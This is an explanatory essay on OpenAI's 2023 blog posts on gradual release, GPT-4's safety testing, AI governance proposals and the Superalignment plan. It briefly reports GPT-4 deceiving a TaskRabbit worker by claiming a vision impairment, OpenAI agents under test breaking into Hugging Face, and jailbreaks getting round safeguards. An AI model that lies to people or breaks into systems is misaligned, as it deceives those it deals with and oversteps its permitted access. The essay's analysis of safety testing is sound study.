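# OpenAI's blog in 2023: from "Planning for AGI and Beyond" to the board crisis and the Preparedness Framework

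## OpenAI in 2023 and its case for releasing AI gradually

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In late November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Its success made OpenAI the best-known AI developer in the world. Throughout 2023 the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, used its blog to explain how they meant to build AI more capable than people, how they would keep it safe, and who should be able to stop them.

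A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. In 2019 the company had added a for-profit arm to raise money and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. Any return above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a management company that controlled the business, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The Associated Press (2025) reported that such a decision would effectively have ended the Microsoft partnership.

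OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By February 2023 the company was using a looser definition, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. From May 2023 it used "superintelligence" for AI dramatically more capable than AGI.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. It also commits to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believes advocacy alone would not be enough. The promise to stop competing therefore applies only once another project is close to AGI, and until then OpenAI intends to remain among the leading developers.

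Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to act on acceptable values. OpenAI's main method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

OpenAI's main posts and papers of 2023 were:

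- 11 January: a study, with outside researchers, of language models in disinformation campaigns
- 31 January: *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, a detection tool
- 24 February: *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman's case for gradual release
- 14 March: *GPT-4*, the launch of a new flagship model
- 17 March: *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper on language models and jobs
- 5 April: *Our approach to AI safety*, a defence of the company's practices
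- 22 May: *Governance of superintelligence*, with a proposal for an international authority
- 5 July: *Introducing Superalignment*, a new team for aligning superintelligence
- 17 November: the board's removal of Altman
- 29 November: Altman's return as chief executive
- 14 December: *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the new team's first large result
- 18 December: the Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging catastrophic risk

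### The argument of "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

Altman's February post defends what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, watches what people do with it, fixes what goes wrong, and then releases a stronger one.

OpenAI's case for gradual release starts from the difficulty of predicting AI's effects. Altman wrote that what seems right in theory "often plays out more strangely than expected in ...", and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. If that is right, a laboratory cannot work out in private what its model will do to the world. Altman added that the stakes are relatively low while models are weak, so an early mistake does less harm than the same mistake made later. Early releases should therefore reduce the number of times developers have only one chance to get something right. Gradual release also gives people time to experience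 the systems, economies time to adapt, and governments time to write rules. A company that worked in secret until it had AGI would deny society that time and would first discover unexpected effects when they could do the most harm.

OpenAI's researchers still tried to forecast AI's effects. In the January study, they and colleagues at Georgetown and Stanford warned that language models could make propaganda campaigns cheaper and more persuasive, and found no single safeguard that would prevent this. In *GPTs are GPTs*, OpenAI researchers and a co-author at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers.

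The case for gradual release also depends heavily on the assumptions that lessons from weak models apply to strong ones and that the releases don't use up the time they are supposed to provide. Most of the criticism was directed at one of these two assumptions.

Altman wrote that releases might empower malicious actors, disrupt societies and economies, or speed up an unsafe race. He said the balance of benefits and harms "could shift" at some point, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. He also listed outside checks that he thought were important or might become so. Very few of these statements included a date or a trigger.

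| Statement | Date | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before new releases | None for the audits; more detail "later this year" | None |
| Independent review before training begins | "At some point" | None |
| Agreement among leading developers to limit growth in training compute | "At some point" | None |
| Public standards for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model | None | None |
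| Government insight into large training runs | None | "Above a certain scale", with no figure |
| Change of plan on continuous deployment | "At some point" | A shift in the balance, with no measure |
| Stopping work to assist a rival (2018 Charter) | None | An example only: a better-than-even chance of success within two years |

### A small example: the text classifier

The detection tool OpenAI released on 31 January is a small example of its gradual approach. Schools were worried about students handing in ChatGPT's work, and OpenAI offered a free classifier that labelled a text as likely or unlikely to be AI-written. OpenAI reported that, on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

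Those rates are worse than they look, because when AI text is uncommon, most flagged essays are written by people. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI. The classifier flags 26 of the AI essays and 81 (9%) of the 900 human ones. Only about one in four flagged essays is AI-written, so a teacher who trusted the label would accuse about three honest students for every guilty one. If half the essays came from AI, about three flags in four would be right.

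The classifier may be more accurate on ordinary essays than on OpenAI's test texts, because ordinary essays may be easier to classify. The Decoder reported that it scored 0.97 on the ordinary validation texts and 0.66 on the difficult set, on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. OpenAI told users not to rely on the tool as their main evidence, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that it "will be wrong sometimes".

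OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July, citing its low accuracy. This could count as gradual release working properly, because the tool was weak, the stakes were modest and the release was easy to reverse. But OpenAI had published the error rates on launch day, so it's hard to tell what six months of public use added to what it already knew.

### Do releases buy time or spend it?

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared OpenAI's post to an imaginary pledge by ExxonMobil to carry on as an ordinary oil company until climate change becomes a real threat, and then do everything environmentalists want. Such a pledge would be welcome, but it would leave open who decides when the threat has become real.

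Alexander's main objection was that alignment researchers need years to learn how to control powerful AI, while each impressive release attracts money and competitors, which brings powerful AI closer. He pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved within a year from about 2043 to 2031. This is weak evidence, because he himself thought the shift was something of an overreaction, and a forecast can't show how much of the change OpenAI caused.

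His argument about pace was stronger. Altman's premises support releasing AI in small steps, but they don't, on their own, support taking those steps quickly. Taken literally, his argument would have OpenAI release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

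Alexander tried to supply the missing reasons, and offered these as guesses about what OpenAI's staff believed:

- Safety research on strong models teaches more than research on weak ones. If careful developers have a two-year lead, they should spend it just before models become dangerous, and keep going at full speed until then.
- If researchers find the cheap efficiency gains now, later progress will depend on buying more hardware, which is slow and visible. Gains left undiscovered could let a future AI improve itself suddenly.
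- A frightening but limited accident will probably be what makes governments act, and it's better for that to happen five years before the real danger than five months before.

He doubted all of it. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted only months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. The plan also depends on companies that are racing today becoming cautious later, when they would have the most to lose by slowing down. He still called the post an encouraging sign, and asked OpenAI to follow it with firmer triggers, starting with who would judge a rival's chance of reaching AGI.

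Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the other assumption. Altman had sent him a draft, and Soares published his remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023). He expected capabilities to jump sharply at some point, whatever OpenAI's release schedule, and thought practice on weak systems would do little to prepare anyone for it. He also noted that developers can learn from a model by studying its inner workings, without releasing a stronger one, and that the field already had years of such work to catch up on.

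Altman wrote in the draft that gradual release would "avoid" situations with only one chance, but the published post uses "minimize". Soares called the passage about a shifting balance too vague to understand and asked for more detail. Altman added "around continuous deployment", which narrowed what OpenAI might change but still gave no threshold. He also added a sentence saying that safety progress should grow relative to capability progress.

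Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI improves smoothly, and OpenAI has more or less agreed that its case does too. In a later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that if AI advanced in sudden jumps, it would be right to treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. It had done that in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called that worry misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. However, the harmlessness of one weak model is little evidence for a policy about strong ones, and in the February post Altman himself expected the final stages of the transition to go "pretty quickly". A release policy also can't help with harm that occurs before release. The evaluation group METR reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test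 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### GPT-4 as the test case

OpenAI announced GPT-4 eighteen days after Altman's post. The model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. The release was only partly gradual. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the model at once, but developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI first gave image input to a single partner.

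OpenAI's preparation was substantial by the standards of the time. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, training ended in August 2022, and the company spent more than six months testing and adjusting the model before release. Over 50 outside experts, covering fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system cause harm or break its rules. OpenAI used their results in further training. For example, when an early version gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, the company collected more data to teach the model to refuse.

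After training on human feedback alone, GPT-4 still complied with some harmful requests and was too cautious with harmless ones. So OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a grader. The grader used a written rubric to sort each answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model being trained for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

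OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on safety. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content, and it followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a public set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests, and the first two figures measure compliance with its own rules. The company acknowledged that users could still get round the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written for that purpose.

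The most searching outside test of GPT-4 had serious gaps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, checked whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC gave it a program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task, but could not give it extra training for the task and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version with that extra training, but released GPT-4 without such a test.

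The system card also contains evidence for Alexander's objection. OpenAI had recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how different launch plans would affect racing between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the release more quietly would reduce racing. OpenAI described the method as experimental, and the published forecast does not include the size of the reduction. Still, OpenAI went ahead without the further delay, though it gave concern about racing as one reason for the six months it had already spent before the release.

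OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, training method and details of how it had built the dataset. Its Charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. The GPT-4 technical report gives a second reason, "the competitive landscape". In February, Altman had suggested that developers might one day agree to limit the growth of training compute, and that governments should be able to see large training runs. The March report gave no compute figure, so outsiders could not have used it to check compliance with such a limit or to begin examining the training run. OpenAI did say it planned to share more technical details with additional third parties.

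One result in the report bears on the premise that prediction fails. OpenAI fitted a curve to much smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is the model's final error in predicting the next piece of text, and *c* is the error that no amount of computing removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Forecasts of its success on programming problems were also close, except on the easiest group, where it did worse than expected. Other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on one reasoning task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. So the premise still holds for particular abilities, including the dangerous ones, for which the report has no comparable forecast. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so OpenAI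 could have tied at least some of its February statements to that amount.

### The pause letter and OpenAI's reply

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It quoted Altman's sentence about independent review before training and limits on compute, and added, "We agree. That point is now." The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it with hundreds of others, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The number of signatures later passed 31,000.

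The letter set no test for "now" either. It cited a race between developers and systems that were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and the six months it proposed was a round number. When a company makes a commitment without saying what would trigger it, anyone can announce that the moment has come, and the company has nothing specific to say in reply.

OpenAI published its next general statement on safety two weeks later, on 5 April. The company was under pressure by then because Italy had banned ChatGPT and the US Federal Trade Commission had received a complaint, as 101feeds' *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023) recounted. The post deals mostly with these more immediate concerns about children, personal data and false statements.

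OpenAI wrote that it had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 and that later systems might need longer. It wanted regulation to require rigorous safety evaluations, and effective governance at a global scale "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". This answered part of the letter's concern, but the letter asked for a delay after GPT-4, and OpenAI was describing one before it. OpenAI had also delayed only the release, which did not stop it from training a stronger system in the meantime. The post never mentions the letter. It also leaves out AGI, independent audits and limits on compute, though Altman's post six weeks earlier had included all three.

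OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The GPT-4 technical report gives the improvement on the company's internal factuality tests as 19 percentage points. The two figures are consistent if the scores rose from roughly 48% to 67%, which would mean that GPT-4 still failed about a third of a deliberately difficult test.

OpenAI opened more of its work to outsiders during the rest of the year. On 11 April it launched a bug bounty that paid up to $20,000 for security flaws, but nothing for getting a model to misbehave. In June it offered $1 million in grants for AI tools that help defend against cyberattacks. In September it began recruiting for a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could ask to test its models. OpenAI set the terms of all three programmes, and none gave outsiders the power to delay a release.

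## Who should set the rules for advanced AI

In 2023, OpenAI and its researchers proposed giving different outsiders authority over different AI systems. Users and the public would help decide how ChatGPT behaves. Governments would regulate frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best existing ones and might have dangerous abilities. An international authority would inspect work on superintelligence.

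### How a chatbot should behave

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains how the company controls ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 16 February after users had complained about biased and offensive answers. The people who rate the model's answers during training follow guidelines that OpenAI writes. These range from specific rules, such as refusing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as not taking sides on controversial topics. The guidelines can't cover every request, so the model has to generalise from the rated answers.

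OpenAI proposed that society set wide limits that no user could change. Within those limits, the company would choose its models' default behaviour with help from the public, and users could adjust it to their own values, even if OpenAI strongly disagreed with the results.

Nobody speaks for society on such questions. OpenAI wrote that setting all the limits itself would break its Charter's promise to "avoid undue concentration of power". It also didn't want to leave everything to users, because that could produce assistants that help with malicious uses or just reinforce people's existing beliefs. So the scheme needed a way for the public to decide, which OpenAI did not have.

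In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), published three months later, OpenAI's nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 for teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. A representative group of people would exchange opinions, deliberate and reach a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish its findings by 20 October and release its code.

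OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for its Democratic Inputs to AI grants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance found far more than ten qualified teams and chose ten with a range of backgrounds and methods.

One team, Collective Dialogues, built a process for finding policies that people on opposing political sides could support. It combined AI-written policy clauses with human steps such as expert editing and a final vote. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But each session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them.

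Another team, Inclusive.AI, worked on this problem of minorities with strong views. It gave people voting tokens to spread across many statements, so they could show how much they cared about each one. Participants thought a voting method was fairer and more democratic when it recorded how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say.

Other results made the approach look harder. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. High approval in an online exercise may therefore partly reflect who signed up.

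OpenAI said at the start that the experiments were not meant to be binding "at least for now", and that the teams' answers mattered less than better methods. Its suggested questions were also narrow. They covered topics such as whether assistants should give medical advice or emotional support, but not whether a model should be released. OpenAI chose questions about behaviour because it could test the recommendations by changing a model, which is a sensible reason for a pilot. But the same announcement called for strong public oversight of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems, and the grants did little to develop such oversight.

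In January 2024 OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. The team had two members at the time, Malay Mail (2024) reported. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey that compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The survey went further than the grants because public answers changed the rules, but OpenAI still chose which changes to accept.

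By 2026 OpenAI was using "democratic" mostly to mean elected government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its policy blueprint for the United States, argued that representative government should decide how fast AI advances. That would at least give the public's decisions legal force, which a company-run citizens' panel cannot do.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They made two proposals about institutions and added that researchers still had to find out how to make superintelligence safe.

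The leading developers would coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. Such a limit needs an agreed measure of capability, which is a problem because particular abilities can improve or reverse unexpectedly, as GPT-4 had shown. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, though more efficient methods would gradually weaken it.

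The second proposal was an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. It would supervise any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a model. Companies would begin by voluntarily following some of the rules the agency was likely to set, and individual countries could then make them law. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

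OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies, so GPT-4, its own best product, would have been exempt.

The nuclear comparison works best for the training stage. Nuclear inspectors mainly track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and can be weighed. The nearest equivalents in AI are specialised chips and electricity. A very large training run needs a lot of both, and OpenAI suggested tracking compute and energy use. Once training ends, however, the model is a file that someone can copy and take elsewhere, and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

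A compute threshold also goes out of date. OpenAI wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year. If the compute needed to reach some dangerous ability halved every year, a threshold set at today's requirement would be 32 times too high after five years. Regulators could keep lowering it, but then they would have to inspect more and more projects. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done.

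Membership is probably the hardest problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily and keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. An AI authority that treated the leading powers as leniently would be of little use, since the leading developers are in the United States and China. The IAEA also relies on the UN Security Council, where both governments have a veto, to act against a country that breaks the rules. OpenAI's agency would restrict deployments itself, a power the IAEA lacks over weapons programmes.

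International oversight of nuclear technology took years to establish. The IAEA was founded in 1957, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* noted, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. OpenAI thought superintelligence might be only ten years away. It also did not say who would set the threshold or at what level.

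Smaller steps might be quicker than a treaty. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about Cold War-style measures that lower the risk of conflict without one. The participants' suggestions included crisis hotlines, sharing information about AI incidents, and joint red teaming.

### Would stopping development need global surveillance?

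In the May post, OpenAI also explained why it was building something so dangerous. It cited the expected benefits and argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult. OpenAI said that because the rewards are enormous, the cost is falling and more groups are trying to build it, a halt would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

This argument is in tension with the proposal for an inspectorate, which would have to find every project above a threshold to supervise them all. If an authority can find them by tracking chips and electricity, it could use the same information to enforce a halt. The inspectorate would fail as well if large projects could hide from it.

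OpenAI could fairly reply that developers have more reason to cooperate with an inspector who will let them continue than with one who will close them down. A permanent ban would also have to cover smaller and smaller projects as costs fell, which might well eventually require intrusive surveillance. So the claim has some merit as an argument against a permanent ban, but much less against a pause of a year or two for the few companies that can afford the largest training runs.

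OpenAI's leaders have since moved towards this view. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs to catch up. They did not explain how to detect a developer that refused to slow down, but they no longer treated this practical problem as a reason to rule out restraint.

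### Licences and voluntary promises for frontier models

Six days before the superintelligence post, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a licence if a developer broke the safety rules.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked out the case for national rules in more detail that July. The authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. They identified three features of frontier models that make ordinary regulation difficult:

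- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, both during development and after release.
- Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- Capabilities spread quickly, because others can copy, steal or reproduce a model.

Together, these features support acting early. A model may already have spread by the time a regulator responds to harm, and a company that tests only for the dangers it expects may miss an important one.

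The paper therefore proposed that experts and governments develop safety standards, and that developers register with regulators and report on their work. The proposed standards included risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and continued monitoring once a model is in use. Governments would also need a way to enforce the standards. They could give a regulator power to punish violations, or try to prevent dangerous releases by requiring a licence before a company deploys a frontier model, or even before it trains one.

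The first step was a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made at the White House on 21 July. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Companies faced no specific penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

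Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Meta and Amazon joined later. The Forum has published technical advice and helped develop shared safety resources through a $10 million AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. This work may well have been useful, but a forum of developers is a poor substitute for a regulator because its members would have to act against one another.

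OpenAI's researchers also considered who should be responsible for AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. It proposes seven practices, including human approval for some actions and a reliable way to shut an agent down.

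### Do such rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Many critics suspected that OpenAI wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford. Licences and audits have fixed costs, which a large company can spread over many customers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction to win laws that would hurt open-source competitors.

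OpenAI's main answer was to exempt models below the threshold, which does protect most start-ups. The exemption gives less protection to companies about to reach the frontier, the rivals an incumbent has most reason to fear. Licensing may still be a good idea, since a new developer's model could be as dangerous as OpenAI's. But the companies already above the threshold should not be left to decide where it is set or how much it costs to meet the rules.

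Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it's hard to say how much difference OpenAI made. The company replied that EU policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the aim of safe AI.

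OpenAI can defend this as consistent, since it wanted strict rules for dangerous future systems and light ones for existing products. But the strict rules would then always apply to systems it had not yet released, and in 2023 only the light ones would have restricted it. The rules it supported once its models became much more capable are a better test of its position.

### OpenAI's position since 2023

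In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily let the federal government review their models should receive protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, two years after recommending a licensing agency there, he said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

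The June 2026 blueprint partly returned to OpenAI's earlier position. OpenAI now wanted a law requiring yearly independent audits of large developers, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, before public release. OpenAI also wrote that the law should not give companies a blanket exemption from liability. It still wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

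But CAISI could not stop a release. It would test the model and recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could go ahead anyway. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the plan reasonable and liked that testing by a civilian agency would not turn into licensing. For anyone who accepts the July 2023 paper's argument about capabilities spreading after release, the agency's inability to block a release is the blueprint's main weakness, because publicity may embarrass a company into waiting but can't undo the theft or copying of a model.

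In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted company rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. These bars would apply during a model's development, before its release. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

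Pachocki's essay shows why voluntary restraint is difficult. He expected AI to play a growing part in building its successors, and did not think the field as a whole should greatly speed up this research. OpenAI was pursuing it anyway, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the same problem across the industry, where executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals for limits they felt unable to adopt safely alone. An enforceable rule could solve this, because each company would know that the others had to slow down too.

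Three days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made part of it company policy. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors, and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had not previously supported because its models had improved so much.

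Lehane also answered the old objection that regulation favors incumbents. He wrote that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and that they would reduce the concentration of power because those laboratories currently set most of their own rules. The second point is strong, but it depends on a regulator that can overrule the laboratories, and Lehane did not say that CAISI should be able to block a release.

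The closest thing to a national law was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican congressmen Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026 with Democratic support. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September Lehane backed parts of the bill, including the audits. Altman had suggested independent audits to the Senate in 2023, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described Lehane's endorsement as the company's first support for a federal mandate. Eleven AI bills had passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*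 (2026).

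## How to supervise AI systems more capable than people

Audits and licences only help if someone knows how to make an AI system safe and how to check the result. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that OpenAI had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI, which they thought could arrive within the decade.

Training on human feedback depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters couldn't reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted, or even whether it was safe to run. They would have to reward code that looked right, so training would push the model to produce such code whether or not it was right.

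### The plan for an automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's answer was to build an AI about as able as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align stronger systems. Getting the first such researcher right would take three kinds of work:

- **Training.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems. OpenAI would also study how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
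- **Validation.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- **Stress-testing.** OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

A new team under Sutskever and Leike would lead the work. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It added in a footnote that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. These commitments were much firmer than Altman's statements in February because they included a date, an amount and a test that OpenAI could not pass just by declaring success.

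One objection is that OpenAI would have to trust the first automated researcher before it had the methods that researcher was supposed to develop. A capable but misaligned system could produce research with a flaw that people miss. Leike replied that the first system would only have to help align the next model, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence, and that the next model could then help align the one after it.

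This reply is reasonable for the first step, when people can still check most of the work. It's weaker for later steps, because an error that one model misses could pass to all its successors. It also assumes that people can recognise good alignment research, although researchers often disagree about which work is good.

Three OpenAI studies from 2023 tested parts of the plan. The first two came out in May, before the team existed.

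### Using GPT-4 to explain another model's neurons

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published on 9 May, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the search inside a model. A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. GPT-4 read passages alongside one neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "color-related words". Using only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on a set of passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect match scored 1.

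OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. The method also worked less well on larger models, which is worrying for a tool meant to inspect superintelligence. But scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, so OpenAI hoped the technique would improve along with AI.

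Even the highest-scoring explanations were less accurate than their scores suggested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated in 64% of the cases where the explanations implied they would, and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons did activate. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence.

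The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4 writes that a neuron responds to "2000" and "2001" when it responds only to "2000". Half the explanation is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score because the ten passages will rarely include "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour. For example, if certain neurons represent the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving them the activations they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most such tasks, the neurons GPT-4 had linked to a concept had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so the problem may be as much with studying neurons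 one at a time as with GPT-4's explanations. OpenAI had warned that the explanations described correlations and left out a neuron's downstream effects.

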